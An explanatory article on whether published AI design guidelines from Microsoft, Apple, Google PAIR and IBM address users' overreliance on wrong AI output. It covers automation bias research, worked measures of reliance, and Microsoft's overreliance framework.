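# Do usability-oriented AI design guidelines address overreliance?

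## What do overreliance and usability mean, and how is overreliance measured?

Companies and researchers publish guideline sets, which are lists of recommendations for designing products that use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions, draft text, write code or recommend decisions. A typical recommendation is to explain what the system can do, or to make its mistakes easy to correct. Many guideline sets grew out of usability work, which studies how well people can get things done with a product. But a product can feel quick and pleasant while its user accepts one wrong answer after another. Whether a guideline set addresses this problem depends partly on what usability covers and partly on how researchers count the wrong answers that people accept.

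### Usability

The usual definition of usability comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines it as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals in a particular setting, and divides it into three parts. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet that user's needs and expectations. ISO confirmed the standard in 2023, so the 2018 wording is still current.

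On this definition, accepting a wrong answer is a usability failure, because accuracy is part of effectiveness. A diagnostic tool is not very usable if doctors approve wrong diagnoses with it, even if they do it quickly. But whether an error counts as a usability failure depends largely on the goal the designer specifies. If the goal is to finish a report, a report with an invented figure may count as finished, and a user who never noticed the figure will also be satisfied.

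ISO lists avoidance of harm as a separate outcome, alongside usability. The standard also has a category of "use error" for user actions that lead to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect, and it notes that users may be unaware of such errors. Accepting a wrong AI answer seems to fit this category, but the same entry excludes unexpected results caused by a malfunction, and a manufacturer could plausibly call the wrong answer a malfunction. The standard predates today's chatbots, and it is hard to say whether accepting a wrong answer counts as use error.

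### Reliance and trust

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or incomplete, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example of overreliance in which lawyers submitted a court brief without knowing that a language model had made up six of the cases the brief cited.

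These terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. People sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust because it saves time or because they have no alternative. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

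Trust calibration means matching a user's trust to how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Good calibration should produce appropriate reliance, and some researchers treat the two as the same thing. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) does so in its definitions. Treating them as the same is risky when evaluating whether a design works. A survey can show that users feel suitably cautious, but researchers still need to check whether those users rejected the system's wrong answers.

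### The two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favor automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It is one of several causes of overreliance. A person may also accept a wrong answer because they lack the knowledge to judge it. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow wrong advice, either without checking it or despite other evidence.

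Both appeared in a flight simulation that Skitka ran with 80 students and described in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

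Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though their instruments contradicted it. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it, because its advice was right on the other 88 events. Judged by the total score alone, the aid would have looked like a success. The aid was 94% reliable, but when Skitka asked the students afterwards, they put the figure at about 82%. They underestimated its reliability and still followed it about two times in three when it was wrong, which is hard to explain as too much trust.

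Omission errors matter for AI products because there may be nothing on the screen to reject. If a contract summary leaves out a clause the reader needs, making the reader confirm each sentence will not restore it. Experiments in which people accept or reject a recommendation mostly measure commission errors, unless the recommendation is that nothing is wrong.

### Evidence from current AI systems

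The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that automation bias occurs in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Its main example is a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an annotation experiment of this type, which varied the system's error rate, the pay scheme and whether participants had to supply a correction when they rejected a suggestion. The effort result matters for design because the designer decides how many clicks a correction takes.

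Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In their account, the harder an output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust the system too much. High accuracy can also have this effect, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The review excludes conference proceedings, where researchers in human-computer interaction publish much of their work, so it covers psychology and medicine better than interfaces.

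*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison has no unaided baseline, so the drop in accuracy combines the loss of help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues also set the error rate themselves, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

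Another study, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did have a baseline. In simulated diagnoses by 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomized study in which a state-of-the-art language model biased physicians' diagnostic reasoning even when the model was wrong.

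### Measuring reliance: two interfaces

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how many of an AI system's answers people accept. Suppose a system answers in 100 cases and is right in 80. With interface A, a person accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Interface B adds friction, a design element intended to slow the user down or add a step. With interface B, the person accepts 70 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones.

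| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 12.5% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 84% |

Overreliance here is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts, 14 of 20 with A. Underreliance is the share of right outputs that the person rejects, 4 of 80 with A. Final accuracy is calculated on the assumption that rejecting a wrong output leads to the right answer and rejecting a right output leads to a wrong one. This is true for yes-or-no questions, but with more options a person may reject one wrong answer and choose another. Under this assumption, the person gets 76 + 6 = 82 answers right with A and 70 + 14 = 84 with B.

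With B, the person caught eight more of the system's errors but also rejected six more of its correct answers. Overreliance therefore fell by more than half, while accuracy rose by two points.

The size of the gain depends on how good the system is. If *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *O* the overreliance rate and *U* the underreliance rate, then

final accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

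At *p* = 0.8, one percentage point of underreliance lowers accuracy four times as much as one point of overreliance, because right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones. If the rates in the table stayed the same, B would lose its advantage once the AI was right in more than about 84% of cases. With an AI right 95% of the time, accuracy would be about 92% with A and 87% with B. In practice, the rates would probably change too. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a designer may reasonably accept lower accuracy if one wrong drug dose does more harm than several unnecessary second checks.

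Some studies report only how often people agree with the AI, which is 90% for A and 76% for B. Agreement alone is not very informative because the same rate can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time. The person's final accuracy could be as high as 100%, if they reject only the AI's errors, or as low as 33.3%. By the same reasoning, a person who accepts 76 of the 100 outputs in the example could have a final accuracy anywhere from 56% to 96%.

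### First answers and other measures

A person who accepts an AI's wrong answer might have given the same answer without it. To tell whether the AI influenced the answer, many researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's output and let them revise. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far people shift toward the AI's number.

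Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore uses two further measures from earlier work. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

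The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Suppose the person with interface A had answered all 100 cases first and got 72 right. Of the 14 wrong outputs they accepted, 8 matched their own wrong first answer and 6 replaced a right one. They kept a right first answer despite a wrong output in 6 more cases, so relative self-reliance is 6 of 12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that divides the number of right answers changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. If the person and the AI initially disagreed in 32 cases, that formula gives 6 of 32, or about 19%. The same behavior counts as 70% overreliance on one definition and 19% on another, so percentages from different experiments are comparable only if the denominators match.

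Researchers have not settled on one approach. Of the 22 experiments in that review, ten compared the final decision with the AI's advice, as in the table above, and ten used the relative measures. The other two measured whether the advice helped or harmed compared with the person's first answer. Thirteen experiments measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. A study that left out underreliance would report interface B's 40-point improvement but not the right answers people lost by using it.

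In at least one experiment, 20 of the 22 studies asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's output. This may itself lower overreliance, because answering first is a forcing function, a step that requires users to think before accepting output. Most products do not ask users to answer first, so overreliance in ordinary use could be higher than these experiments suggest. Of the 22 studies, 20 also recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise.

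All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single moment of acceptance, that a long answer can be partly right, and that a request for career advice has no correct answer to compare against. A user may keep a draft's argument, delete two of its facts and overlook another that is false. The researchers suggest measuring how much of the output remains in the user's final text and tracking whether users open sources or otherwise check what they read. They also propose controlled studies with planted errors. These studies are the closest to the count for interfaces A and B, because whoever runs the study knows in advance which statements are false and can count how many the user leaves in.

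## What do the general guidelines say about accepting wrong AI output?

Microsoft, Google and Apple each published a set of AI design guidelines in May or June 2019, and all three companies still had one online in 2026. The guidelines are meant for any product that uses AI, from photo albums to route planners. Microsoft's 18 guidelines hardly address the problem of people accepting wrong output. Apple's machine learning guidance is mostly about preventing mistakes and fixing ones that people have already spotted. Google directly warns designers about users who trust a system too much, but one of its rules for automation could make the problem worse.

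### How Microsoft chose its guidelines

Microsoft's set began as a research project. For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) gathered 168 candidate recommendations from AI products and company guidelines, public articles about AI design, and academic papers. Three of the researchers sorted these into 35 concepts. The team then dropped the concepts it considered too vague (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product (such as "establish that the bot is not human"), or not particular to AI, which left 20 guidelines.

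Eleven members of the team then spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 guidelines in 13 products and features, among them email filters, a navigation system and a news feed. This was a modified heuristic evaluation, a method that normally uses a list of guidelines to find faults in an interface. The team mainly used it to find faults in the list. They merged guidelines that overlapped, split one that covered three things, and dropped several that they could not find in use, which left 18. After later rounds with 49 practitioners and 11 experts, they changed only the wording.

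Two of the 20 guidelines, "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate", were directly relevant to overreliance. The team found few applications of either, decided that both were instances of Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt", and removed them as separate guidelines. They also dropped the advice to "be especially conservative in the beginning", partly because no product they examined seemed to follow it and partly because it concerns the model more than the interface.

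This way of choosing favors whatever products already do. If hardly any product in 2018 told users when to take over, the advice may have been unimportant, or the industry may have been neglecting it. In the later study with practitioners, Amershi and colleagues allowed for neglect by counting violations as evidence that a guideline mattered, and explaining the system's behavior was one of the most violated guidelines. But the only reason they give for the earlier cut from 20 guidelines to 18 is a shortage of applications.

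The guidelines were also written so that a designer could check whether an interface follows them by looking at it, so each one is a rule of roughly three to ten words that starts with a verb. A designer can easily see that an edit button is missing, but overreliance is much harder to see because the screen looks the same whether or not the user has checked the answer.

Amershi and colleagues removed "build trust" because they preferred specific guidelines "likely to contribute to building trust", so building trust remained a goal. Their introduction is mostly about people trusting AI too little, because unpredictable behavior confuses users, erodes their confidence and leads them to abandon the technology. They also mention that people can come to serious harm when they cannot understand or control a system, such as a semi-autonomous car. But the words "overreliance", "automation bias" and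 "complacency" appear nowhere in the paper or its long appendix of examples, where "bias" mainly means social stereotyping. Amershi and colleagues call the result "AI usability guidelines", which seems accurate.

### When the user has not noticed the error

A tool that summarizes leases might give the notice period as one month when the lease requires two, and the tenant might believe it. The most relevant of Microsoft's 18 guidelines here are the two about setting expectations and the five under the heading "When wrong".

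| Guideline | Can it help before the user notices an error? |
|---|---|
| 1. Make clear what the system can do | Sometimes, if the task is outside the system's scope |
| 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | A little, as a general warning |
| 7. Support efficient invocation | No |
| 8. Support efficient dismissal | No |
| 9. Support efficient correction | No |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Yes, if the system detects its own doubt |
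| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Only if the user looks at the explanation |

An edit button beside the notice period would satisfy the guideline on correction, and a button to close the summary would satisfy the one on dismissal, but the tenant has no reason to press either. The guideline on invocation instead helps when a system has failed to offer something. One practitioner, for example, wanted a navigation app to record where a bike was and could find no way to ask. Even then, the user has to know that something is missing.

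Making AI output easy to correct still matters for overreliance. In the experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, and some of them may have suspected that a label was wrong but left it. Following Microsoft's advice on correction and dismissal should help such users accept fewer errors. Users who don't suspect an error first need help noticing it.

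One example in the appendix combines both parts. A web search engine changed the spelling of a query, displayed a note saying so, and offered a link back to the original. A practitioner gave this as an application of efficient correction. The note showed the user that there was something to check, and the link, which is the only part Guideline 9 covers, made the check easy to act on.

The guideline on how well the system works comes closest to addressing overreliance, and revisions brought it closer. The original version advised designers to set appropriate expectations. The researchers later split it in two, and one half advised designers to help users understand what level of performance to expect. Only the final wording mentions how often the system "may make mistakes". Even so, a short phrase can be enough to satisfy the guideline. One practitioner rated a music app as clearly applying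 it because the app introduced its recommendations with "we think you'll like".

Even a more informative warning would not tell the tenant which summary is wrong. If the tool announces that one summary in twenty contains an error, the tenant can only check every summary or none. Zhao and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* that systems which communicate their limitations give people realistic expectations and so reduce the risk of overreliance. This is plausible, but a general warning may achieve little. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. They might have followed even more without the warning, but the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison.

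The guideline about what the system can do helps in fewer cases. If the tool displays a notice that it cannot read handwritten amendments, and the lease has one, the tenant knows to check it. Two Microsoft guidelines outside the seven, to limit disruptive changes when a system adapts and to notify users when its capabilities change, could also help people keep their expectations up to date. A tenant who learned last year that the tool was good at notice periods may be wrong about this year's version.

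Guideline 10 is the only one of the seven that can protect a user who does not suspect an error and takes no action, because the system responds to its own uncertainty. But its full text is narrower than its title: the system should ask for clarification or offer less when it is "uncertain about a user's goals". That does not cover the lease tool, which gives a wrong answer even though the tenant's goal is clear. At least one practitioner read the guideline more broadly and complained that an email filter did not indicate when it was unsure about a message. On that reading, Guideline 10 would catch some errors but miss every wrong answer that the system is confident about.

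The guideline to scope services is also a weak substitute for the one the team merged into it. Telling users when to take control warns them, but a system can scope its services without any warning, for example by showing four suggestions where it would normally fill in one. The user may still pick the first without checking it.

The last guideline in the group asks for an explanation the user can "access". In one of the applied examples, shoppers could click "Why recommended" to see why an item was suggested. People who already find a suggestion strange will probably click, but someone who believes the notice period the AI gave has less reason to. Whether reading an explanation helps people catch errors has to be tested in experiments.

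None of the 18 guidelines asks designers to have users verify anything. This is a little surprising, because Amershi and colleagues knew of such advice in 2019. They cite the design researchers Donald Norman and Kristina Höök, who had recommended safeguards such as verification steps to prevent unwanted actions by intelligent systems. They also describe research on explanations as a way "to support human verification of proposed actions". Norman and Höök were apparently thinking of systems that take actions, such as an assistant that might delete a file, so their verification steps would not necessarily have helped with a false statement in a summary.

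The omission is defensible because practitioners tested the guidelines on ten kinds of product, including music recommenders, step counters and photo organizers, where a mistake usually wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. A listener can hear that a song is wrong. Amershi and colleagues also warn that high-risk areas such as robot-assisted surgery and financial systems may need specialized guidelines. In 2026, however, Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page still offered the 18 guidelines as "evidence-based best practices" for designing AI user experiences, and people now use AI products for help with leases as well as music. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, part of its current design system, now includes "Prevent overreliance on AI" as a separate principle.

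### Apple's advice on mistakes

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists 59 guidelines from the set that Apple announced in 2019. Several reduce the number of errors that reach users, which protects those who would not notice an error. Apple tells designers to take special care with features that act without being asked, and never to "rely on corrections to make up for low-quality results". This last rule goes beyond anything in Microsoft's set because it bars designers from treating an undo button as an excuse for a bad model.

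Apple also generally advises against showing low-confidence results, provided that confidence tracks quality. Suppose a system produces 100 results, 20 of them wrong, and has low confidence in 15, of which 10 are wrong. Hiding those 15 leaves the user with 10 wrong results instead of 20, but it also removes five correct ones, and the remaining results all look equally certain. This is probably worthwhile for most consumer apps, but a doctor using a medical product might prefer to see a doubtful finding, marked as doubtful.

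By 2024, Apple was recommending four ways to handle mistakes: statements of the system's limitations, corrections, attributions and indications of confidence. An attribution is a short note on where a suggestion came from, such as "Because you've read mysteries". It can help people discount a bad suggestion, since someone who bought the mysteries as a present will know to ignore the recommendation. But Apple also suggests that designers decide what attributions are for, and the possible aims include helping people understand the feature, minimizing the impact of mistakes, and promoting trust in the app over time. An attribution written to promote trust may read differently from one written to help people judge a suggestion.

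Apple's *Corrections* page describes corrections as the way people "fix mistakes that apps make", and its example is a photo app that crops a picture badly. People can usually see a bad crop at a glance, but they can't tell that a notice period is wrong just by looking at it. Much of the advice about making corrections quick and familiar is sensible for photos but doesn't help with errors that people can't see.

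Apple notes that a confidence figure, such as a "97% match" for a song, does not give people enough information to choose, so designers should translate it into something people already understand. Apple also warns that showing low-quality results prominently is likely to "erode trust in your app". The company's interest and the user's coincide if the designer responds by showing fewer bad results, but they conflict if the designer keeps those results and makes their weakness less conspicuous.

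Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* now has separate pages on machine learning and generative AI. Both were in the index at the end of October 2026, and Apple had linked to both from a 2025 talk on designing with generative models. Apple's documentation on generative models still directs developers to the older machine learning guidance before they build a feature with their own model.

### What the company guidelines have in common

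Wright and colleagues compared all three sets. Microsoft had 18 guidelines and Apple 59, while Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) had 113. (PAIR, short for People + AI Research, is a team at Google.) The researchers broke the three sets down into 194 separate statements, sorted similar ones together, and arrived at 12 categories:

- the value of AI, privacy and fairness
- the training process and training data
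- errors and user feedback
- expectations, explainability, multiple options, confidence and calibration

Wright and colleagues have no category for overreliance or for checking output. Their "Calibration" category contains six Apple guidelines about setting up a feature for a particular user, such as letting people cancel the process at any time, and has nothing to do with trust. They file the guideline "Beware of confirmation bias" under training data. Google's advice to help users calibrate their trust is in the category on expectations, which also contains nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines.

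The errors category has 26 guidelines, most of them about preventing, classifying or recovering from mistakes. Judging by its title, Google's "Diagnose errors that users don't perceive" covers exactly the tenant's situation. But it makes the product team responsible for finding the error, which suits faults that a team can find by testing better than a one-off mistake in somebody's lease. The full list contains no instruction for designers to have users check an output before accepting it.

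This comparison is a good guide to the companies' headlines but not to the detail beneath them, because Wright and colleagues mostly sorted short titles. A company can put a warning in the text under a heading about something else, as Google repeatedly does. The researchers also point out that a few very large companies control these guidelines and may have incentives to emphasize different things from the rest of the field. Their comparison cannot show whether such incentives explain the missing category. The simplest explanation is that most of the products in question in 2019 suggested songs and routes.

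### Google's advice on trust

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of its guidebook, goes much further than Microsoft's guidelines or Apple's machine learning guidance. It tells designers that users "shouldn't trust the system completely" and should know when to apply their own judgment. It cites research on people who trust AI to do things it cannot do and on people who are too suspicious of software. Google has revised the guidebook since 2019, and its 2024 conference session on generative AI products, *People-centered AI*, drew on what the company called a recently updated edition. The version of the chapter online in August 2026 has a good deal of practical advice on over-trust, although most of its examples come from a running app, a plant identifier and navigation.

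The best of this advice concerns missing information. In one example, a running app recommends a route after 6 p.m. and warns the runner that it has no data on street lights. Google PAIR contrasts this with a message that only tells the runner to be careful. The specific warning is better because it tells the runner what to check, even if the route looks fine. Similarly, a navigation app could tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only once an hour, and a lease tool could tell the tenant that it processed the main contract but not the two attached amendments.

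Google PAIR also suggests showing users sets of images that the system tends to get wrong alongside sets that it handles well. This is a much better way to follow Microsoft's advice on communicating how well a system works than giving an accuracy figure. A hiker who knows that a plant app confuses poison oak with blackberry can be careful about those two plants, but couldn't learn to do so from a figure of 80% accuracy.

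The chapter includes a version of the verification step that Microsoft's list lacks. In the summary, Google PAIR recommends "prompting the user to check the output in low-confidence/high-stakes situations". The slash could mean "and" or "or". If it means "and", an app that was confident but wrong about a poisonous plant would not prompt the user to check. The chapter's airport example suggests "or", because it depends on the stakes and does not mention confidence.

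Google PAIR is fairly skeptical of confidence displays. It advises designers to test whether showing confidence improves decisions, and to leave it out if not. If designers sort results into high, medium and low confidence, they should make clear what the user should do in each case. Google PAIR also warns that a misleadingly high confidence figure may cause people to "blindly accept a result". Oddly, this warning about too much trust appears under the point that showing confidence "could create mistrust".

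Google PAIR's chapter similarly introduces its account of how trust develops over time as advice on building the right level of trust, but the four stages are establishing trust, growing it, maintaining it, and regaining it or preventing its loss. No stage covers reducing trust when users trust the product too much. Some of the advice within the stages should help with calibration, such as stating clearly what the product cannot do. The advice to "jump-start initial trust" by pointing to third-party sources that people already trust is more doubtful. The running app, for example, first shows routes from the local parks department and then personalized ones, but a runner's confidence in the parks department is no evidence about the app's own routes.

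The chapter's example of a high-stakes explanation has the same ambiguity. A runner is recovering from an injury, and the app explains that its suggested route has an even surface, little climbing and a slow pace. According to Google PAIR, the runner "needs confidence in the app's recommendation". That is true if the route is suitable, but otherwise the runner needs to find out that it isn't. The explanation could either build confidence or reveal a problem, since a runner whose doctor has forbidden even gentle hills can see that the route includes some climbing and edit it. The explanation would be worse if a designer took the stated aim literally and kept only the details that sound reassuring.

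Google PAIR states that more trust is not always better. It asks product teams to place interactions on a scale that ends in "Too much trust", and to consider which of them would inflate trust. It also gives a commercial reason to tell people that a prediction might be wrong. They may trust that prediction less, but they may use the product more in the long run because it disappoints them less often.

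### Silence and harmful advice

Microsoft's 18 guidelines mostly fail by leaving out overreliance, not by giving advice that makes it worse. A team could follow every one of them and the tenant would still give notice a month late. But the guidelines would not have stopped the team from adding a check, and their advice on correction would have helped a tenant who had doubts. The guideline on efficient dismissal is about AI services that the user does not want, so it gives only weak grounds for objecting to a compulsory check.

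Omitting advice about accepting wrong AI output does some harm if a team assumes the list is complete, but the team can simply keep all 18 guidelines and add to them. Harmful advice is harder to deal with because someone has to notice it and decide not to follow it.

The clearest candidate for guidance on accepting wrong AI output is in the part of Google PAIR's chapter on maintaining trust. Google PAIR recommends increasing automation in small steps, with feedback from the user. This is reasonable, but it then tells designers: "Automate more when trust is high, or risk of error is low."

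Because the rule joins its two conditions with "or", it recommends more automation in three of the four combinations of high or low user trust and high or low risk of error. One of the three is high trust in a system with a high risk of error. A user in that position is probably already overrelying on the system, and more automation removes some of their chances to notice a mistake.

Of the rule's two conditions for automating, low risk of error is easier to defend than high trust. In the earlier example, the person using interface A got 82 of 100 answers right. If the product had acted on its own outputs without asking, it would have got 80 right, and the six errors that the person caught would have gone through. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, automation would be more accurate, at 95% against about 92%, because this reviewer would reject more right answers than wrong ones. At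 these rates of overreliance and underreliance, automation becomes more accurate once the AI is right in more than about 86% of cases. So a low risk of error is a decent reason to automate, at least where a mistake does about as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. High trust is not, because a person can trust a system that is right 80% of the time as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

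Automating a task because the user trusts the system overlooks that a better interface might have helped the user catch more errors. A reviewer who trusts the system too much catches few errors, so removing the review in the example loses only two points. With interface B, the same review would have produced 84 right answers.

In their discussion of future work, Amershi and colleagues suggest a safer version of the same idea, in which a product could show users several options until the model performs well enough to act on their behalf. A team can measure that performance without asking users how they feel about the model.

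The chapter's main recommendation is that trust should match reliability. When it does, high trust implies a low risk of error and the rule does no harm. The example that follows is also more careful than the rule. After a runner has met a daily goal on easy routes for several months, the app asks whether to recommend harder ones, so it relies on a record of success and the runner can decline. But the rule includes no step for finding out whether a user's trust is deserved, and Google PAIR's suggested questions for users are largely about trust and satisfaction. A team that used them could easily find that trust was high and go on to automate. Changing "or" to "and" in the rule would rule out the worst case. It would also delay automation for users who do not yet trust a reliable system, which fits Google's advice to let people get used to automation gradually.

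## Which guidance names overreliance, and what does it ask designers to do?

Guidance published since 2019 covers products that write reports and answer questions, and some of it names overreliance. IBM made appropriate reliance a design principle in 2024. Microsoft published a procedure for reducing overreliance in 2025, and under its current design system, any product that scores badly on overreliance fails. This guidance asks for much more than an edit button and a general warning. But a Microsoft design can pass mainly by including disclaimers and source links, and its score does not depend on whether users catch errors.

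### IBM's principle on trust and reliance

*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) sets out six principles for products that generate text, images, code or music, with four strategies for each. Under the principle "Design for Appropriate Trust & Reliance", designers should help users judge which outputs to rely on and which to reject, by making them alert to inaccuracies, biases and other flaws. The wording covers underreliance as well as overreliance, and the aim is to help users decide well about each output rather than to make them feel good about the product.

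One of the four strategies, "Use friction to avoid overreliance", is for designers to encourage users to think critically about outputs, with mechanisms that "slow them down at key decision-making points". Google PAIR's advice to prompt users to check doubtful or high-stakes output is the closest match among the 2019 guidelines, but it does not include slowing users down.

Weisz and colleagues call these mechanisms cognitive forcing functions and give three examples: offering several outputs to choose from, highlighting uncertainty, and requiring users to create something or make a decision before they see the AI's output. Only the last makes users think for themselves, because they can ignore a highlight or pick the output that reads best.

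The example from a real product is even weaker. Google's Bard chatbot displayed several drafts of each answer, which, according to Weisz and colleagues, can encourage users to slow down and consider which drafts are better. If the lease tool displayed three summaries that disagreed about the notice period, the tenant would have a reason to open the lease. If all three gave the same wrong period of one month, the error would look more certain. The paper offers no evidence that Bard's drafts slowed anyone down, and it also uses them to illustrate a different strategy, teaching users that one prompt can produce many outputs.

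A tool can ask for approval without adding much friction. Another of the paper's examples is GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and requires the programmer to accept or reject each suggestion by pressing Tab or Escape. Weisz and colleagues mention this requirement because it limits what Copilot can do by itself, but a programmer can press Tab without reading the code.

The team added the principle in the second round of work, after feedback from a research workshop and from IBM's own designers. It had decided that explanations were one way to achieve appropriate reliance, not an end in themselves. In the next round, 18 design practitioners looked for examples of the principles in nine commercial products and rated how relevant and clear each principle was. The four who rated this one as not relevant had all examined image or music generators, where they thought overreliance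 mattered less. The team kept the principle and added examples of what can go wrong with creative output, such as bias and poor quality. Amershi and colleagues had been less willing to keep advice on telling users when to take control.

However, Weisz and colleagues state that IBM's principles are not hard rules and that designers should judge which strategies suit their product. A team could leave out friction altogether and reasonably claim to have followed the principles.

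### Microsoft's overreliance framework

Microsoft's guidance grew out of three problems its researchers observed among users of generative AI. Vorvoreanu describes these problems in *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, a talk about the research. Even advanced users tend to think of generative AI as a kind of web search, people are generally not inclined to verify its output, and those who want to verify it often find this difficult. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) sets out three design goals derived from barriers like these. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil, 2025) gives product teams a procedure built around those goals.

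In the online version, Microsoft states that people accept wrong or incomplete output "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors", which makes overreliance largely a design problem. Microsoft also calls overreliance "one of the main barriers to user success" and lists lost productivity, abandoned products and severe harm among its consequences. It therefore makes a usability case for reducing overreliance, which it did not do in 2019.

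The framework is for products that draw on a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results. It would cover the lease tool, because the lease itself is the source, but not a chatbot that gives career advice from its training data.

#### Assessing the risk

A product team first identifies what kinds of mistakes the system makes, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect. Microsoft notes that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so a low error rate does not rule out overreliance. The team then considers what would happen if users accepted the mistakes, and whether the consequences differ between uses of the product. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline, and gives the example "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data" for a product whose users are new to their jobs and know little about AI.

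Microsoft's last set of risk factors concerns users. Overreliance is more likely if they have little AI literacy or domain expertise, are unfamiliar with the task, or have high overall trust in AI. Treating high trust as a risk is at odds with Google PAIR's rule that designers should automate more when trust is high. Microsoft adds that the risk of overreliance is greater when an AI system can act without giving the user a chance to review the action.

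Microsoft recommends finding mistakes through systematic measurement, red teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail) and user feedback. Feedback is the least useful of these for detecting overreliance, because a user who believes a wrong answer, such as a tenant given the wrong notice period, will not report it.

#### Three goals

The second part of the framework contains the design advice.

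| Goal | Measures that Microsoft suggests | 2019 guidelines cited |
|---|---|---|
| Create realistic mental models | Introductory screens, tooltips, disclaimers, messages while the system is working | 1, 2 and 11 |
| Signal to users when to verify | Highlighting uncertain words, stating doubt in words, forcing functions | None |
| Facilitate verification | Sources and explanations that are reliable and easy to find | None |

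A mental model is a user's understanding of how a system works and where it fails. A user with a realistic mental model knows, for example, that a chatbot generates text rather than just retrieving it.

Microsoft's broad list of forcing functions includes general friction, time to think, confirmation dialogs, and AI that critiques an answer or asks the user questions about it. These differ widely in how much they require of the user. A user can click through a confirmation dialog without thinking, so it adds friction but is hardly a forcing function in the strict sense. A question such as "Which clause sets the notice period?" is harder to answer without looking at the contract.

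For the lease tool, each of the three goals would lead to a different change. An introductory screen could explain that summaries sometimes get dates and periods wrong. If the model was unsure of the notice period in a particular summary, the tool could highlight it or ask the tenant to confirm it. The tool could also show the relevant clause next to the summary, so that the tenant could check it in seconds. The last two changes would help with this particular lease, whereas the introductory screen only warns the tenant about errors in general.

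Microsoft links Guidelines 1, 2 and 11 to the first goal. These cover what a system can do, how well it does it, and why it did what it did. Microsoft links none of the 18 guidelines to the other two goals. Vorvoreanu's talk also places these three under mental models and includes no others. This is good evidence, from the company that wrote the guidelines, that the 2019 set can help users understand a system in general but offers little help when they have to decide whether to check an answer.

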